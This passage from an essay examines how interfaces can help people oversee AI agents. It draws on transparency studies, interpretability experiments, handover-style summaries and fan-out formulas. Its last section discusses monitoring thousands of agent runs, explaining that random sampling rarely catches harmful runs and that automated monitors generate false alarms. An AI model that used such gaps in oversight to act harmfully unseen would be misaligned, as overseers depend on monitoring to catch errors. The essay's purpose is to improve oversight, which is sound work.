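van de Merwe and colleagues searched for experiments on agent transparency in safety-critical work published between January 2000 and January 2021. They found 1,714 records and kept 17 experimental studies. All of them predate today's language-model agents, so they are best read as history that suggests what to test now.

In six of the 17 studies, people judged an agent's proposals; in five, they supervised an agent and could step in; and in six, they only monitored it. More transparent displays tended to help people who judged proposals or supervised, usually without adding to their workload, but helped less consistently when people only monitored. Of the nine studies that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and the others found no effect. The quality of the evidence varied, with sample sizes ranging from 10 to 176 and 12 of the studies using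 participants who were not experts in the work.

If this pattern holds for today's agents, displays should help most when the user has something to decide, such as whether to approve a plan. They should help less when they show a live feed of a run the user doesn't intend to interrupt.

Where information appears may matter as much as how much is shown. In experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators, reports on automatic activity helped when they appeared beside the relevant equipment, along with spoken and visual messages. In a later experiment, where an agent ran the whole plant and separate displays showed its activities, operators performed no better overall and detected fewer process deviations. The type of automation also differed, so the separate displays may not have been the cause. But the participants who struggled to follow a webpage and a chat panel at once had a similar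 problem.

Later work by the same group suggests that the benefit extends to experienced professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 ship's navigators to interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that the group's collision-avoidance work found effects on situation awareness and task performance but not on mental workload.

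### A clear model with a mistake in it

People can understand how a system works and still fail to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a statistical model. The model multiplied a few features of each apartment by fixed weights and added the results. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some participants and eight for others. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

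In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although following them more closely would have improved their estimates.

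The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than participants who couldn't, even though the weights showed where the error came from. The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

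Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. In their third experiment, participants estimated every price before they knew there was a model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, seeing the weights was almost no disadvantage for participants who also saw a note that an apartment was unusual. Both results fit the explanation that people had too much to look at.

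Predicting an apartment price is far simpler than running an agent, and the participants, who received a flat fee, lost nothing if they were wrong. Still, the experiments suggest that a user can know exactly what an agent will do next without knowing that it is a mistake, a distinction the second premise overlooks. They also suggest two remedies. An interface could point out what is unusual about a case, such as a supposedly empty folder that contains 40,000 files. It could also ask the user what she expects before showing her the agent's answer. A user who has just written that she expects two or three duplicates will probably look harder at a list of 14. Such questions take time, so they suit only important steps.

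### Tests with language-model agents

Recent tests with language-model agents provide no strong evidence that showing people more detail helps them catch more errors. In the 2026 trace study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants missed as many wrong answers with an improved display as with the old one.

People may also ignore information that is available. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) recorded people's brain activity while they built software with AI. With an ordinary assistant, the most common sequence was to write a prompt, read the AI's output and then look at the code (26 per cent of cycles). With an agent, the most common sequence was to go straight from the prompt to the finished app, skipping the output and the code (28 per cent). Users can find a broken button by trying the app, but they could easily miss a password that the agent has stored insecurely.

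The paper suggests that participants had to reconstruct the system's state when they checked the agent's work through the app, which may have contributed to the higher mental load measured while they looked at the app. If so, people who skip the trace still have to work out what happened during the run, but they do it later and with less information.

A full test of the three premises would have to follow users from their first glance at a display to a successful repair. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment along these lines. Participants worked on programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with an obvious failure, or code with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks. The researchers tracked participants' gaze and on-screen actions, and examined how they moved from superficial checking to proper evaluation,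 and then to detecting and fixing the defect. This design can distinguish people who never looked at the faulty code from people who looked at it and saw nothing wrong, which matters because the two groups need different displays.

Acting in time also means knowing when to leave the agent alone. *When to Intervene?* (2026) collected 1,259 runs by agents that browse the web and edit documents. The runs contained 1,403 errors, and the dataset records when each one began, when the agent showed signs of recognising it, and whether the agent recovered by itself. A user who interrupts at the first wrong click may be correcting something the agent would have fixed two steps later, but if the user waits, the agent may send the wrong document. The third premise therefore requires the user to know what the agent is doing and to judge whether an error will last and what damage it will do in the meantime.

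### Choosing what to show, and when

The most common way to avoid excess detail is to show a brief status and provide more detail on request. *From Review to Reuse* finds three recurring principles in earlier work: give an overview of the whole process, keep each step traceable, and involve the user selectively. The improved display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested roughly followed the first two principles, but it did not help participants catch more errors.

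Showing details on request only helps users who ask for them. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of people who build multi-agent systems, quotes one as saying that developers usually start thinking about transparency "when things don't go as expected". Users are probably similar. A user who unexpectedly finds four croissants in her cart will open the log, but she has no reason to open it if the agent estimated a ticket price without telling her. The brief status therefore has to include anything that would make her suspicious, such as the fact that a price is an estimate.

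Yocco's *Identifying Necessary Transparency Moments In Agentic AI (Part 1)* proposes choosing those facts through a Decision Node Audit. Designers and engineers map every step of the agent's process and mark the points where it makes a best guess instead of following a fixed rule. They then write a plain message for each important guess. In his example, an insurance company's agent displayed only "Calculating Claim Status" while it assessed claims, and customers doubted that it had read the police report. The agent generated more than 50 events per claim, which the team reduced to three messages about the photographs of the damage, the police report and the policy terms.

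Yocco bases how prominently to show a step on its impact and whether the user can reverse it. Renaming a file needs only a passing notice, while deleting a server needs permission beforehand. The principle is sound but hard to apply, as two of his own examples show. He lists archiving an email as irreversible but recommends an undo option for it, and he lists sending a draft to a client as reversible, although the client may read it before the user can take it back.

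He also suggests asking people to think aloud while they watch the agent work. Whenever someone asks "Wait, why did it do that?" or "Is it stuck?", the researcher notes the time, and the team adds an explanation at that point. In a study of a scheduling assistant, a silent four-second wait led people to ask whose calendar it was checking. Showing two messages in turn during the wait reduced the anxiety they expressed.

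The test finds the moments when users know they are confused. It would miss the Operator users who didn't realise the agent had failed, because they had no question to ask. Yocco's evidence is also about confidence and anxiety, and he doesn't report testing whether people found more mistakes. A message about comparing a photograph with "500 vehicle impact profiles" could reassure a customer just as well if the comparison were wrong.

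The audit suits processes that engineers can diagram in advance, such as an insurance claim. They can't fully diagram an agent that chooses its own steps, and a language model makes a best guess at nearly every step. For such agents, designers can instead group actions by their consequences. A display limited to the agent's guesses would also miss mistakes that the agent doesn't treat as guesses, such as deleting the photographs.

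### Coming back to a run

A user who returns after three hours needs to know what has changed since she last looked, and she can't learn this efficiently from either a status line or a full log. Haldar writes in *Human-Agent Interaction Is Becoming the Bottleneck* that a day of working through many agents leaves him disoriented and unable to reconstruct what he accomplished. He built a tool that lists all his sessions across projects and lets him resume any of them. He uses it daily but still wants a paragraph or two at the top summarizing the work, with links to the sessions behind it.

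Signal Path suggests borrowing a format that hospitals use when one clinician hands a patient over to another at the end of a shift. According to the essay, important details used to get lost in these handovers, and in the early 2000s hospitals adopted a four-part structure from the US Navy's submarine programme: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. For the conference trip in which the venue's hotel turned out to be full, a summary in this form might read as follows.

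| Part | Summary for the returning user |
|---|---|
| Situation | Waiting for you since 12:40. Five of eight steps finished; no room booked. |
| Background | You approved a refundable room at the venue. The venue is full. |
| Assessment | The nearest room within budget is across town and non-refundable. Two hotels did not respond, so there may be others. |
| Recommendation | Approve the room across town, or raise the budget by £40 a night. |

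The user can decide from this without reading the log. The first two parts can come mostly from the software's records, but the model has to write the other two, so they need links to the searches behind them.

Neither essay reports a test of such summaries with users of agents. The success of structured handovers in hospitals would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that summaries help these users, because both people in a hospital handover have medical training and the one taking over can question someone who saw the patient. Researchers could test the summaries by planting an error in a long run, sending the user away for an hour, and checking whether she finds the error faster with the summary than with the log.

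### One user and many agents

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots that one person can manage at once. A simple estimate, which also works for software agents, is

fan-out = (time an agent can be left alone / time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose each agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of its user's attention. While one agent works, the user has time to attend to 12/3 = 4 others, so she can manage 5 in total.

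This estimate is too high if she first has to work out what each agent has been doing. If that takes 2 minutes, each visit lasts 5 minutes and the fan-out falls to 12/5 + 1 = 3.4, or three agents in practice. If she runs five anyway, a full round takes 25 minutes. In that time, each agent works for 12 minutes, has her attention for 5 and is idle for 8.

Longer runs help less than the simple formula implies, because the user has more to catch up on. Let *A* be the time an agent works alone, *I* the time the intervention itself takes, and *r* the minutes of catching up needed per minute of the agent's work. Then

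fan-out = *A* / (*I* + *rA*) + 1

The two estimates diverge quickly when *I* = 3 and *r* = 1/6, the ratio of 2 minutes of catching up to 12 minutes of work.

| Time each agent works alone | Simple estimate | Estimate with catching up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 5 | 3.4 |
| 24 minutes | 9 | 4.4 |
| 1 hour | 21 | 5.6 |
| 4 hours | 81 | 6.6 |

The second estimate never exceeds 1/*r* + 1, which is 7 here, however long the agents work alone. This assumes that catch-up time grows in proportion to the length of a run, which may not be true. A good summary would reduce *r*, and one that halved catch-up time would raise the limit to 13. On these assumptions, a person who supervises many long runs gains more from better summaries than from agents that can work alone for longer.

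Both formulas also assume that agents need attention at convenient intervals and that the user knows which one to check. In practice, three agents may need attention in the same minute. The programmer with three monitors checks one of her agents every twenty minutes because nothing tells her when it needs her. A single list of all runs, with those waiting for her at the top, would help with agents that have stopped to ask a question. It wouldn't help with an agent that is doing the wrong thing without stopping to ask, because the list would place it among those that don't need her.

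Anthropic has given a figure of about 30,000 agents running at once. At five agents per person, supervising that many would take 6,000 people. One person reading about each agent for a minute would need 500 hours, and most of the runs would be over by then. At this scale, people can read only a small selection, and what they find depends largely on what is selected.

Reviewing a random sample of runs finds few problems when they are rare. Suppose 30 of the 30,000 agents do something harmful and reviewers read 300 runs chosen at random. The chance that they see at least one of the 30 is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.99³⁰). A program that checks every run could find many more. If it catches 90 per cent of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, reviewers receive 27 real cases and about 300 false alarms. Reviewers can read all of these, but since only about one in twelve is real,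 they may start to dismiss the flags, much as users with approval fatigue accept prompts. The program also has to block the fastest harmful actions itself, not just flag them.
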